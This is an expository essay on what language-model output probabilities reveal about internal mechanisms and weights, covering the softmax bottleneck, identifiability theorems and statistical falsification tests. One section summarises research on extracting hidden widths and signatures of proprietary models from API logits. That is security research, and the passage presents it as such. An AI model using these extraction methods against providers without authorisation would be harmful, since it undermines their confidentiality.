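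Saphra and Wiegreffe explain that in causal modelling, a causal mechanism is a function that turns causes into effects. By that standard alone, the whole network is a single mechanism that turns a context into a distribution, and anyone who varies the context and records the distribution is studying it. The narrow definition excludes this work only because it also requires researchers to examine intermediate representations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar boundary. It includes behavioural methods in the wider field of interpretability, but reserves "mechanistic" for the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

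Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a mechanistic explanation as one that is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. It helps to apply these criteria to a claim about outputs, such as "this model gives plural verbs a high probability after plural subjects".

A model-level explanation is about the network itself, not the surrounding chatbot or agent, so the claim about plural verbs qualifies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that such explanations are meant to show why the model has the output distribution it does, which makes the distribution the thing to be explained. An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. In their counterexample, a pen falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it, which is not an ontic explanation because the aether doesn't exist. The claim about plural verbs is ontic, since the network does compute the probabilities.

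The claim about plural verbs fails the causal-mechanistic clause, which requires a step-by-step account with no unexplained gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast two explanations of why a heated metal rod expands. One cites the law that all metals expand when heated. The other describes how the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them. The claim is like the first explanation because it states a regularity without describing the steps that produce it.

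They don't spell out the falsifiability clause as they do the others, but a claim is usually called falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. A low probability for "are" after plural subjects would count against the claim about plural verbs. The claim therefore meets three of the four clauses and lacks only an account of the steps.

The need for such an account also motivates their distinction between two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer also closely match the model's. For example, suppose someone uses long division to check whether 738 is divisible by 9. An explanation that they added the digits and checked whether the sum was divisible by 9 would give the right answer for every number, but the person never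 calculated the sum, 18.

### The redescription objection

Saying that a language model predicts the next token describes what it does, and so can't settle a debate about the causal mechanisms responsible. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for arguments such as the sceptics' argument that a model can't understand anything because it merely predicts the next token. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, similarly point out that the training objective reveals little about how a model achieves it.

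The objection also applies to some descriptions of a model's internals, such as "it multiplies matrices", another of Millière and Buckner's examples. They argue that even a complete mathematical description of the network, as one enormous function, would not by itself explain its behaviour in specific contexts.

Conclusions in a model's favour can have the same fault. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on tests of recognising another person's false belief. Tomer Ullman then made minor changes to the tests, and performance dropped significantly. Millière and Buckner take this case to show why inputs and outputs are insufficient evidence about mechanisms, since a person might pass such a test by reasoning about other minds, and a model by matching patterns in its training text. This is a fair point, but Ullman cast doubt on one explanation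 of the model's success using only behavioural evidence.

General descriptions such as "next-token predictor" are most open to the objection that they redescribe a model's behavior without explaining it. That phrase is true of every language model, so it can't explain why one behaves differently from another. A detailed description of a model's output distribution may not be an explanation either, but it limits which explanations could be true.

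### Simulators

Some well-known theories of language models are also, on one reading, descriptions of their distributions. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus describes a model that has learned to predict text as a simulator, which can produce the words of many different characters without being any one of them. One way to make this precise is to treat the probability of a token $t$ after a context $x$ as an average over the characters $c$ who might be writing:

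$$P(t \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(t \mid c, x)$$

Suppose the context makes it 80 per cent likely that the writer is a doctor and 20 per cent likely that they are a patient. If a doctor would write "dose" next with probability 0.10 and a patient with probability 0.01, the model should give "dose" a probability of 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.082. If another sentence shows that the writer is a patient, that probability should fall to about 0.01.

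The equation doesn't refer to hidden states, so two networks with the same output distribution satisfy it equally well, even if only one of them represents the writer internally. In this form, simulator theory is a claim about what a model computes and belongs at Marr's computational level. A supporter might also claim that the network keeps track of the writer in its hidden states and uses that information to predict the next word, but showing that the equation holds would not establish this.

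### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems intelligent but only looks up each input in an enormous table and returns the stored response. The machine, which philosophers often call Blockhead, is an extreme case of a system whose outputs give little evidence of how it works. Beckmann and Queloz compare it to the sceptical view that language models rely on shallow statistics about which words tend to occur together.

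A version of Block's machine for language models would be a table that stores a next-token distribution for every possible context. If someone copied every distribution from a real network into the table, the two would give the same probabilities after every prompt, and no test of outputs could tell them apart. But the network would compute each distribution through its layers, while the table would only retrieve it. So a researcher who knew the distribution for every context still couldn't determine the mechanism from the distributions alone.

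A full table listing a model's output distribution for every context would be too large to build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion contexts of just two tokens. A network with 8 billion parameters that used one parameter for each stored probability would have room for only 160,000 distributions. Researchers can rule out such a table from the model's size alone, without examining its hidden states. A compressed table might fit, but the model would need some procedure to recover its entries, and researchers would want to know what that procedure was.

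A model could still contain partial tables. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single model can combine memorised passages, statistics about short word sequences and rough rules of thumb with more general procedures. The balance can also change during training. In grokking, a model seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly starts to do well on new ones, typically as measures of its internal complexity fall. It can give the same answers to the training examples before and after the change, in which case the change shows only in its answers to new examples.

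Outputs are better at ruling mechanisms out than at confirming them. The same weights and the same context give the same distribution, apart from rounding errors, so a proposed mechanism that implies the wrong distribution must be wrong somewhere. Suppose a researcher proposes that a model makes each verb agree with the nearest noun. That implies "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". If the model strongly prefers "are", the proposal is false as it stands, and the researcher can tell without examining any hidden states. If the model prefers "is", the proposal remains possible, as do any others that make the same prediction.

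A failed prediction doesn't show which part of a proposal is wrong. Machamer and colleagues suggest that if the experiment was sound and the result is repeatable, the assumptions about the starting conditions may be wrong. If those assumptions are correct, scientists can try to find and revise the faulty stage of the proposed mechanism, or abandon the whole proposal.

Block's argument allows for any mechanism. Researchers usually know something about a real model's mechanism, including its architecture, and mathematical results show that its outputs can then reveal a good deal about its weights.

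### Explaining a probability and explaining a reply

Whether the distribution is part of a mechanism also depends on which phenomenon the mechanism explains. The weights and hidden states explain why a network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after a certain prompt, so in that case the distribution is what is being explained. An explanation of why a chatbot wrote "Paris" also includes the sampler, and the distribution is then part of the mechanism.

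In this longer chain, the distribution is an intermediate step. It is also a cause by a test that Millière and Buckner describe. On this test, one thing causes another if changing the first, with everything else fixed, would change the second or its probability. Lowering the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.1 before the sampler draws from the distribution would make the chatbot write "Paris" less often.

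| Account | Why does the network give "Paris" 0.9? | Why did the chatbot write "Paris"? |
|---|---|---|
| Machamer and colleagues | The distribution is the last stage of the mechanism | It is an intermediate stage |
| Craver's phenomenon and parts | It is the phenomenon, not a part | It is one step in the process that explains the reply |
| Marr's levels | It is what the network computes | It is a step in the procedure for writing text |
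| Narrow technical use of "mechanistic" | It is the outcome that causes inside the network explain | The definition covers only the network's share of the answer |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | It is what a mechanistic explanation explains | The question is about the whole system, so it falls outside their definition |

On all of these accounts, reporting the 0.9 does not explain it, but any mechanism a researcher proposes for the network has to produce that figure.

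## How much do output probabilities reveal about weights and representations?

Nearly every language model computes its logits by multiplying its last hidden state by the unembedding matrix. The hidden state typically contains several thousand numbers, while the vocabulary often contains 100,000 tokens or more. Because the hidden state has so many fewer numbers than there are tokens, the probabilities can't vary freely, and the way they vary depends on the weights. Someone who sees only the outputs can therefore work out some facts about the last step of the computation. Mathematicians and computer scientists have found fairly precise limits on what else the outputs can reveal.

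### Two numbers and four tokens

An imaginary model has a last hidden state with two components, $a$ and $b$, and a vocabulary of four tokens. The table gives each token's row in the unembedding matrix, the resulting logit, and the values for the hidden state (1, 0.5).

| Token | Row of $W$ | Logit | Logit at (1, 0.5) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | $a$ | 1.0 | 0.259 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | $b$ | 0.5 | 0.157 |
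| 3 | (1, 1) | $a+b$ | 1.5 | 0.427 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | $a-b$ | 0.5 | 0.157 |

The logits of tokens 3 and 4 always add up to $2a$, which is twice the logit of token 1. Softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns sums into products, and divides them all by the same total. So in every context

$$p_1^2 = p_3\,p_4$$

In the example, both sides come to 0.067.

The equation holds regardless of how the earlier layers compute $a$ and $b$. If an experimenter measures probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.04. No hidden state could produce that result with these four rows, so a single measurement rules them out, as long as the gap is larger than any rounding error. The equation still holds when the temperature changes, because dividing every logit by the same number preserves the relation between them. Truncation breaks it by setting some probabilities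 to zero. In a model that adds a bias to each logit, the two sides differ by a factor that is the same in every context.

Finding that the equation holds is much weaker evidence than finding that it fails, because many different matrices satisfy it. For example, doubling every entry in the matrix leaves the equation true. Observing $p_1^2 = p_3\,p_4$ in a thousand contexts therefore narrows down the possible weights but doesn't identify them.

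There is exactly one equation because four probabilities that add up to one have three degrees of freedom, while the hidden state has only two. In general, the output probabilities of a model with $V$ tokens and a hidden state of width $d$ must satisfy $V - 1 - d$ independent equations of this kind. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, that is 95,903 equations.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) gives the general argument. The matrix $W$ has only $d$ columns, and every logit vector $Wh$ is a weighted sum of those columns, so all the logit vectors lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions. The same holds for probabilities once the experimenter takes their logarithms and subtracts the average over the vocabulary, which removes the unknown constant that all the logits share. Yang and colleagues named this limit on dimension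 the softmax bottleneck in 2018.

### Estimates of hidden width

In 2024 two groups used the bottleneck to estimate the undisclosed widths of models. If all the outputs lie in a space of $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ of them can be linearly independent, and every further output is a weighted sum of those. The number of independent outputs, called the rank, therefore can't exceed the width. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) proved in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that the rank equals the width when both the unembedding matrix and the collection of hidden states have full rank.

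Rounding errors make a model's width harder to infer from its outputs, because they can make every output look slightly independent of the rest. Researchers therefore compute singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary along each independent direction, and look for a sudden drop. Carlini and colleagues used this method to estimate the widths of six open models, and were within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757, while the official width is 768. They concluded that their estimate was correct in a sense, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

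Researchers reported widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two of OpenAI's older models, ada and babbage. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, though a later paper by the same three researchers gives that estimate an upper limit of 4,650. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make such measurements harder, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. Still, they showed that output probabilities can reveal a specific fact about a hidden architecture. Width often increases with the total number of parameters, but it is a limited guide to how a model works, because two models of the same width can process information very differently.

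### The ellipse

Most current models also normalise the last hidden state before multiplying it by $W$. In a common version, the network divides the vector by the square root of the average of its squared components. For (1, 0.5), the average square is 0.625 and its square root is 0.791, so the normalised vector is (1.265, 0.632). Every normalised vector has the same length, so here $a^2 + b^2 = 2$.

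That gives the four-token model a further equation. Its probabilities determine both components of the hidden state, since $a = \log(p_3/p_2)$ and $b = \log(p_3/p_1)$. So in every context

$$\left(\log\frac{p_3}{p_2}\right)^2 + \left(\log\frac{p_3}{p_1}\right)^2 = 2$$

The normalised hidden states lie on a circle, or on a sphere in higher dimensions. Real models then usually multiply each component by a learned factor, and $W$ stretches the result again, so the logits lie on a high-dimensional ellipse whose shape depends on the weights.

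Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, tested whether this ellipse identifies a model. They collected outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss, and from the version of Olmo 2 saved just before the final one. Before comparing one model's outputs with another model's ellipse, they adjusted the outputs to satisfy the other model's linear equations, so that only the ellipse could distinguish the models. The model that produced the outputs was always the closest match by several orders of magnitude, even between the two neighbouring versions of Olmo 2. The test needs only one output, provided it includes the whole vocabulary.

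Recovering the ellipse from the outputs is much harder. An ellipse in $d$ dimensions has $d(d+3)/2$ coefficients, so a model of width 4,096 requires about 8.4 million outputs, and the fitting time grows with the sixth power of the width. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse accurately for a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. For a model with 70 billion parameters, they extrapolated to thousands of years of computing, which they describe as only a rough guide. They haven't proved that no faster method exists. A large model's outputs may therefore determine facts about its weights that nobody can extract in practice.

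### Rankings

Even the ranking of tokens by probability contains information about the weights. In the four-token model, the logit of token 1 is exactly halfway between those of tokens 3 and 4, so token 1 always ranks between them unless all three tie. Only 8 of the 24 possible rankings have token 1 between tokens 3 and 4, and token 1 can never be the single most probable token.

In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) call a token ranking feasible for a model if some hidden state would produce it. For a random matrix with seven tokens and a width of three, 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings, or about 7 per cent, are feasible. This proportion shrinks extremely fast as the matrix grows, so a long ranking from one model is almost certainly infeasible for another.

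They tested this on Pythia 70M, a small open model with a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,304. They took 100 full rankings that the model had produced and checked whether slightly different weights could also produce them. After one training update, in which no weight changed by more than 0.000122, the model could no longer produce any of the rankings they tested. Storing the weights at a lower precision had the same effect.

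Shorter lists distinguish models less well. For each ranking, the researchers looked for the smallest number of top tokens whose order the other weights could not produce. Fewer than 100 tokens were enough to rule out an unrelated random matrix, but ruling out the model one update later took more than 512. They needed the top 2,481 tokens to distinguish a ranking from Olmo 3 8B from those possible for the version of that model trained to follow instructions. Commercial interfaces that return 20 tokens provide far fewer than that.

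This sensitivity is useful for checking which model a provider is running but a poor guide to how a model works. A single small update made every tested ranking infeasible, though such an update is unlikely to change how a network handles grammar or arithmetic. Two models could follow the same procedure and have no full rankings in common. The signature depends on the exact numbers in the unembedding matrix, while most questions about mechanism concern features that would survive a small change in those numbers.

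Recovering the exact weights from rankings also appears intractable. Finlayson and colleagues prove that finding a matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. In a small trial with 128 tokens and a width of 64, they tried to fit new matrices to rankings from a target matrix. This usually failed with more than 50 rankings. With 48 rankings, three of five attempts succeeded, but none of those three matrices could produce any of 2,000 new rankings from the target.

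Recovering the unembedding matrix approximately is easier than recovering it exactly. If the hidden states roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution and all the logits vary by about the same amount, a large collection of full rankings is enough to estimate the matrix up to a linear transformation. The researchers did this for Pythia 70M, but their best reconstruction shared almost none of the model's feasible rankings. They leave open whether someone could fake an individual ranking without finding the weights.

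### Longer continuations

The equations so far concern only the next token. A model's predictions after many possible continuations could also follow a pattern that the unembedding matrix alone wouldn't explain. Golowich, Liu and Shetty study this in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), using what they call the extended logit matrix.

Each row of the matrix stands for a history $x$, the text so far. Each column stands for a future $f$, which is a possible continuation, together with a token $z$ that might come after it. The entry is the log-probability of $z$ after both texts, minus the average over the vocabulary:

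$$L_{x,(f,z)} = \log P(z \mid x f) - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{z'} \log P(z' \mid x f)$$

For example, the entry in the row for "The keys" and the column for "to the cabinet" followed by "are" is the adjusted log-probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet".

The softmax bottleneck limits the rank of this matrix only loosely. For any one future, the corresponding columns have a rank of at most $d$. But each future produces a new set of hidden states, so with $n$ futures the bottleneck permits a rank of up to $nd$, if there are enough histories. A much lower rank would be a property of the model that the bottleneck doesn't imply.

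Golowich and colleagues built such matrices for several open models, with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures drawn from sources such as Wikipedia. To keep the size manageable, they included only the 50 most likely tokens after each future. They found similar results with 200 tokens and with 50 chosen at random. The singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the $i$th proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b and slightly above one half for most of the trained models.

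One half is a threshold because the error of an approximation depends on the squares of the singular values it leaves out. If $\alpha$ is above one half, these squares add up to a finite total however large the matrix becomes, so a fixed rank is enough for any relative accuracy, while if $\alpha$ is below one half, the necessary rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. OLMo-1b had an exponent of about 0.374 before any training. The researchers followed that model through training and saw the low-rank pattern appear early.

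The trained models are only narrowly above the threshold, so "approximately low rank" needs some caution. If an exponent of 0.536 held for an infinite matrix, roughly the largest 9,000 singular values would account for half the sum of all the squared singular values, and reaching 90 per cent would take more than ten trillion. Nobody can check this, because it would require a matrix of all possible texts. The more secure finding is that the exponent stayed almost the same as the researchers enlarged their matrices.

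The pattern also seems to reflect something about the texts. When the researchers matched a history with the one whose row was most similar, the two were usually related in meaning. If one row was nearly a weighted sum of others, the same weights tended to work after the researchers replaced the futures with scrambled tokens. Different models also shared many of these relationships.

In the ideal case, the rank is at most $d$ at every point in the text. The researchers prove that a model has this property if and only if a simple recurrent machine could produce the same distribution. The machine keeps a state of $d$ numbers, multiplies it by a matrix that depends on the token just written, and computes the next probabilities from the result. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, work differently because their attention operations use information from earlier positions in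 the text. A low rank therefore limits, in a particular mathematical sense, how much information about the earlier text affects the predictions, but it doesn't show that the network stores its information in such a state.

### Equal distributions

Suppose two models give exactly the same probabilities in every context. Their unembedding matrices and hidden states can still differ. In the four-token model, someone could double the first component of every hidden state and halve the first column of $W$. The hidden state (1, 0.5) would become (2, 0.5), the row for token 3 would become (0.5, 1), and its logit would still be 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. More generally, for any invertible matrix $G$,

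$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

so no measurement of the outputs can distinguish $W$ and $h$ from $WG$ and $G^{-1}h$. Carlini and colleagues prove that outputs alone can't reveal $W$ exactly in a standard transformer. If the experimenter also uses the normalisation, the remaining ambiguity in principle shrinks to rotations and reflections, but they know of no efficient way to get that far.

Under certain conditions, a linear change of this kind is the only possible difference between the last hidden states of two such models. Roeder and colleagues, among others, proved this result, known as linear identifiability. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, state it for a class of models that includes language models. Write $h(x)$ for the last hidden state after context $x$ and $w_y$ for the row of $W$ that belongs to token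 $y$, and let $h'(x)$ and $w'_y$ be the same quantities in another model of the same width. Choose any token $y_0$ as a reference. If the two models have equal probabilities for every token in every context, and the model with $h$ and $w$ satisfies a diversity condition, there is an invertible matrix $A$ such that, for every $x$ and $y$,

$$h(x) = A\,h'(x), \qquad w_y - w_{y_0} = A^{-\top}\,(w'_y - w'_{y_0})$$

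The diversity condition requires the hidden states and the token rows to vary in all $d$ dimensions. That is, there must be contexts $x_0, \dots, x_d$ for which the $d$ differences $h(x_i) - h(x_0)$ are linearly independent, and tokens $y_0, \dots, y_d$ for which the $d$ differences $w_{y_i} - w_{y_0}$ are linearly independent.

The core of the proof is short. Equal probabilities imply equal log-ratios between any two tokens, so

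$$h(x)\cdot(w_y - w_{y_0}) = h'(x)\cdot(w'_y - w'_{y_0})$$

Writing this equation for $d$ tokens with linearly independent differences gives $d$ linear equations for the $d$ components of $h(x)$. Solving them expresses $h(x)$ as a fixed matrix times $h'(x)$. This matrix must be invertible because the vectors $h(x)$ span all $d$ dimensions.

If two models have identical outputs and a linear map $A$ relates their last hidden states, a linear probe that reads some property from one model's last hidden state can be adjusted by $A$ to read it equally well from the other's. The outputs don't determine the values of individual components, the lengths of hidden states or the angles between them, because a linear map can change them all. For example, the claim that a model represents plurality in component 300 of its last hidden state could be true of one model and false of another with identical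 outputs.

Nielsen and colleagues argue that GPT-2 easily satisfies the diversity condition because its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is far larger than its width. A large vocabulary makes diversity possible but doesn't guarantee it. The estimate of 757 effective dimensions for GPT-2 Small suggests that this version either fails the condition or comes so close to failing that the difference can't be detected at ordinary numerical precision.

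*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) therefore drops both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal width. Part of a hidden state may have no effect on the probabilities. For example, if we append a component $c$ to each hidden state in the four-token model and a zero to each row of $W$, then $c$ could record whether the text is in English, or be a random number, without changing any output. The paper separates this inert part from the part that affects the probabilities, and calls the dimension of the part that affects them the model's effective complexity.

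They prove that two models have equal distributions if and only if an invertible linear map relates the effective parts of their hidden states, and a matching map relates the effective parts of their token rows. For the hidden states, this means

$$P\,h(x) = B\,P'\,h'(x)$$

where $P$ and $P'$ remove the inert parts and $B$ is the map between what remains. The two models must have the same effective complexity, even if one is wider. The theorem leaves the inert parts completely free, so a probe on the last hidden state could find information that has no influence on the next token.

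These results also connect some well-known findings about representations with outputs. Researchers have noticed that the difference between a model's vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that two such differences are parallel, within the effective part, exactly when the log-ratios are proportional in every context $s$:

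$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy}\mid s)}{p(\text{easiest}\mid s)} = \beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{lucky}\mid s)}{p(\text{luckiest}\mid s)}$$

for some non-zero constant $\beta$. The four-token model is a simple case. Row 3 minus row 1 and row 1 minus row 4 are both (0, 1), so $p_3/p_1 = p_1/p_4$, which is another way of writing $p_1^2 = p_3\,p_4$. An experimenter could test a claim about the geometry of the weights this way without access to them. Outside the effective part, vectors that are parallel in one model may not be parallel in the other.

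Some properties hold either in every model with a given distribution or in none of them, which explains the paper's title. Suppose a user gives a model a text and then asks, "Is the text written in English?" In some models, a linear probe on the hidden state after the text, but before the question, could predict the probabilities the model will give to "yes" and "no" after the question. If the relevant information lies in the effective part, every model with the same distribution allows such a probe. This assumes that the models share a vocabulary and that their probabilities are exactly equal.

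### Distributions that are only close

Two separately trained networks will never have exactly equal output distributions. Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal distributions, as measured by KL divergence, do not guarantee nearly equivalent hidden states. For any positive KL divergence, however small, they can construct two models that are at least that close but whose hidden states have no linear relation.

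One construction starts with a model whose token rows all have the same length and point in different directions. Each hidden state is closest in direction to one token's row, which makes that token the most probable. A second model swaps the directions among the tokens and moves the hidden states to match, so each context keeps the same top token but the tokens have different neighbours. Lengthening all the rows in both models brings the top token's probability towards 1 in each, so the KL divergence between the models approaches zero without moving the hidden states.

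| Length of token rows | KL divergence | Linear similarity of hidden states (1 = full) | Log-likelihood variance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 | 1.3169 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 | 1.3178 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

KL divergence is barely affected by differences among unlikely tokens because it weights each token by its probability. Suppose that after "The capital of France is", model A gives "Paris" 0.9998, "London" 0.00019 and "banana" 0.00001, and model B swaps the last two. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.0005. But the log-ratio of "London" to "banana" is +2.9 in model A and −2.9 in model B, and that ratio depends directly on where the hidden state lies relative to the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. Much of the evidence about this geometry is therefore in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. An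 experimenter who samples a few hundred replies would probably never see either word, but one with access to all the logits would see the difference.

A low training loss doesn't guarantee that two models have similar representations either. If each input in a dataset has only one correct label, both models can come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss while their hidden states have no linear relation. Language is somewhat different because many contexts have several plausible next tokens, and KL divergence is sensitive to the ratios between their probabilities. But Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible.

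The last column of the table gives a distance that Nielsen and colleagues designed to avoid this problem. It compares log-probabilities without weighting tokens by how likely they are. For a token $y$, its main ingredient is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_x\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p)} - \frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi(y;p')}\right]}$$

where $\psi(y;p)$ is the standard deviation, across contexts, of the log-ratio between $y$ and the reference token. This measures how unevenly the two models' rescaled log-probabilities differ from one context to another. The full distance takes the largest such value over the tokens, along with similar terms for the reference token and for variation across tokens within a context. It also includes two terms with a very small weight, which ensure that the distance is zero only when the distributions are equal.

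They prove that if this distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity between the two models' hidden states, after a suitable linear transformation, is at most $2d\epsilon$. This dissimilarity is zero when a rotation and a rescaling of the components would turn one model's hidden states into the other's, and it was close to 1 in their constructed examples.

For large models, this guarantee requires a very small distance, because the bound is informative only when $2d\epsilon$ is less than 1. With a width of 2, the distance must be below 0.25, and with a width of 4,096, below about 0.00012. The calculation also currently needs the log-probabilities of all tokens except one. Nielsen and colleagues say the bound isn't tight, and in their experiments distance and dissimilarity seemed to be related even where the bound was uninformative.

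Their experiment with real images illustrates a weaker claim than the theorem. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, and restricted the last hidden state to two components so they could plot it. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one training run, but between the cars and the horses in another. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the linear similarity of their hidden states was only 0.55.

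The researchers compare this pair with the construction in their proof, and the swapped neighbours do look alike. However, the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, so their distributions weren't close. A loss of 1.19 is also far from perfect, as it means a typical probability of about 0.30 for the correct category. The experiment therefore shows that two models can perform equally well with different representations, but not that trained models with nearly equal distributions differ in this way.

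Experiments in the same paper are more encouraging. The researchers trained small networks of several sizes to classify points on a plane, using twenty random initializations for each size, and kept the networks that were more than 90 per cent accurate. Networks with wider layers ended up closer to each other under the new distance, and their hidden states were more similar. The proof describes a worst case that ordinary training may seldom produce in large networks. Nobody has measured how often it occurs in large language models.

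### Earlier layers

Even identical output distributions determine only the last hidden state, $h(x)$. The identifiability proof uses the final multiplication by $W$ and puts no restriction on how the network computes $h(x)$. Two networks could use different methods to test whether a number is divisible by 9 and arrive at the same last hidden state. A version of Block's lookup table that stored a hidden state for every context and multiplied it by the same $W$ would also satisfy the theorem.

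Much smaller changes have the same effect. Someone could rotate the vectors between two layers of a simple network and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. Those vectors would change, but the last hidden state and the outputs would not. The number of layers can also differ, because the theorem treats everything before the last hidden state as a single function.

Knowing the architecture could narrow the possibilities. Carlini and colleagues describe earlier work that reconstructed some simpler neural networks from their outputs, including networks with several layers. Those methods rely on particular features of the networks and don't carry over to large language models, which take tokens rather than continuous numbers as input, contain attention and normalisation, and return outputs of limited precision. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of intermediate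 representations as an open problem. Access to the hidden states reveals their values, but how to explain them remains uncertain because several circuits may account for the same behaviour.

Whether a finding about one model's internals applies to another can depend on whether it concerns the last layer or an earlier one. If two models have the same output distribution and satisfy the diversity condition, a linear probe that works on the last hidden state of one must also work on that of the other after a linear adjustment. A probe on a middle layer may not transfer, because the other model may compute the information it detects at a different stage or not at all.

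## How is a claim about an output distribution made falsifiable?

An output distribution can count against a claim about a model only if the claim rules out some outputs, and many claims don't. For example, "the model is playing a character" fits any reply. If the model is polite and then turns rude, a proponent can say that the character is polite but has a temper. Because no reply could count against the claim, no reply supports it much either.

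According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper criticised psychoanalysis because it could explain every possible behaviour and therefore predicted nothing. Einstein's theory of relativity, by contrast, implied that starlight bends towards the sun, which astronomers could check and might have found to be false. Popper held that a scientific theory rules something out, and that researchers should agree before a test which observations would refute it.

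A falsifiable claim may still have faced only easy tests. The philosopher Deborah Mayo's minimal principle is that we have no evidence for a claim if little has been done that would have found it flawed (Mayo, 2024). Her full requirement, in *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), is that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed any flaws. Suppose a researcher asks a model to continue a Sherlock Holmes story and finds that its Holmes sounds like the original. This barely tests the character claim, because a model that only copied common word patterns would probably pass too.

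### Making the character claim forbid something

In the form given earlier, simulator theory treats a token's probability as an average over possible writers. With only a doctor and a patient, the claim becomes

$$P(t \mid \text{open}) = w\,P(t \mid \text{doctor}) + (1-w)\,P(t \mid \text{patient})$$

where "open" means that the prompt doesn't say who is writing, and $w$ is the weight on the doctor. An average always lies between the values it averages. If the model gives "dose" a probability of 0.10 when the prompt names a doctor and 0.01 when it names a patient, the claim forbids a probability of 0.15 when the prompt leaves the writer open.

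The weight must also be the same for every token. If "dose" has a probability of 0.082 in the open prompt, $w$ must be 0.8. Suppose "hurts" has a probability of 0.02 for the doctor and 0.12 for the patient. Its probability in the open prompt should then be 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.04. If it is 0.09, the claim is false in this form.

The new claim is easier to falsify than the old one because it adds the assumptions that there are only two characters and that naming a writer in the prompt gives the right probabilities for that writer. The list of characters has to be fixed before anyone sees the results, because someone who could add characters afterward could fit almost any set of probabilities.

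Sampled text rarely contradicts a claim about an output distribution outright. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 could output "yes" 400 times in a row, though the chance is negligible. Mayo therefore describes falsification as nearly always statistical. Researchers reject a hypothesis when it fails a test that it would very probably have passed if it were true.

### The parts of a test

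An invented example shows what a researcher has to settle in advance. She suspects that a model favours whichever option comes first in a multiple-choice question. She asks which city is farther north, Rome or New York, and samples 400 answers at temperature 1 with each city listed first.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The model favours the option in first position |
| Rival | The model favours the letter A, wherever it appears |
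| Predicted direction and size | It chooses Rome more often when Rome comes first, by more than 5 percentage points |
| Statistic | The difference between the two rates, divided by its standard error |
| Null | The probability of Rome is the same in both orders |
| Controls | The same wording, temperature and system prompt throughout; a version in which the first option has the letter B |
| Stopping rule | 400 samples for each order, then one analysis |

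The model chooses Rome 248 times (62 per cent) when Rome comes first and 200 times (50 per cent) when it comes second. Under the null, the best estimate of the common rate is 448 out of 800, or 0.56. The test statistic is

$$z = \frac{0.62 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44 \times \left(\frac{1}{400} + \frac{1}{400}\right)}} = \frac{0.12}{0.0351} \approx 3.4$$

If order made no difference, a result at least this large in the predicted direction would occur about three times in 10,000. She can reject the null, but she still needs the control with the letter B to distinguish her hypothesis from the rival. If the model tends to choose the letter A, its answers should shift towards the second option in that control.

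She also predicted how large the difference would be. Mayo recommends calculating, for each possible true difference, how often the experiment would give a smaller difference than the one observed. Here that is about 98 per cent of the time for a true difference of 5 points, 72 per cent for 10 and 19 per cent for 15. The data are therefore good evidence that the effect exceeds 5 points and poor evidence that it exceeds 15.

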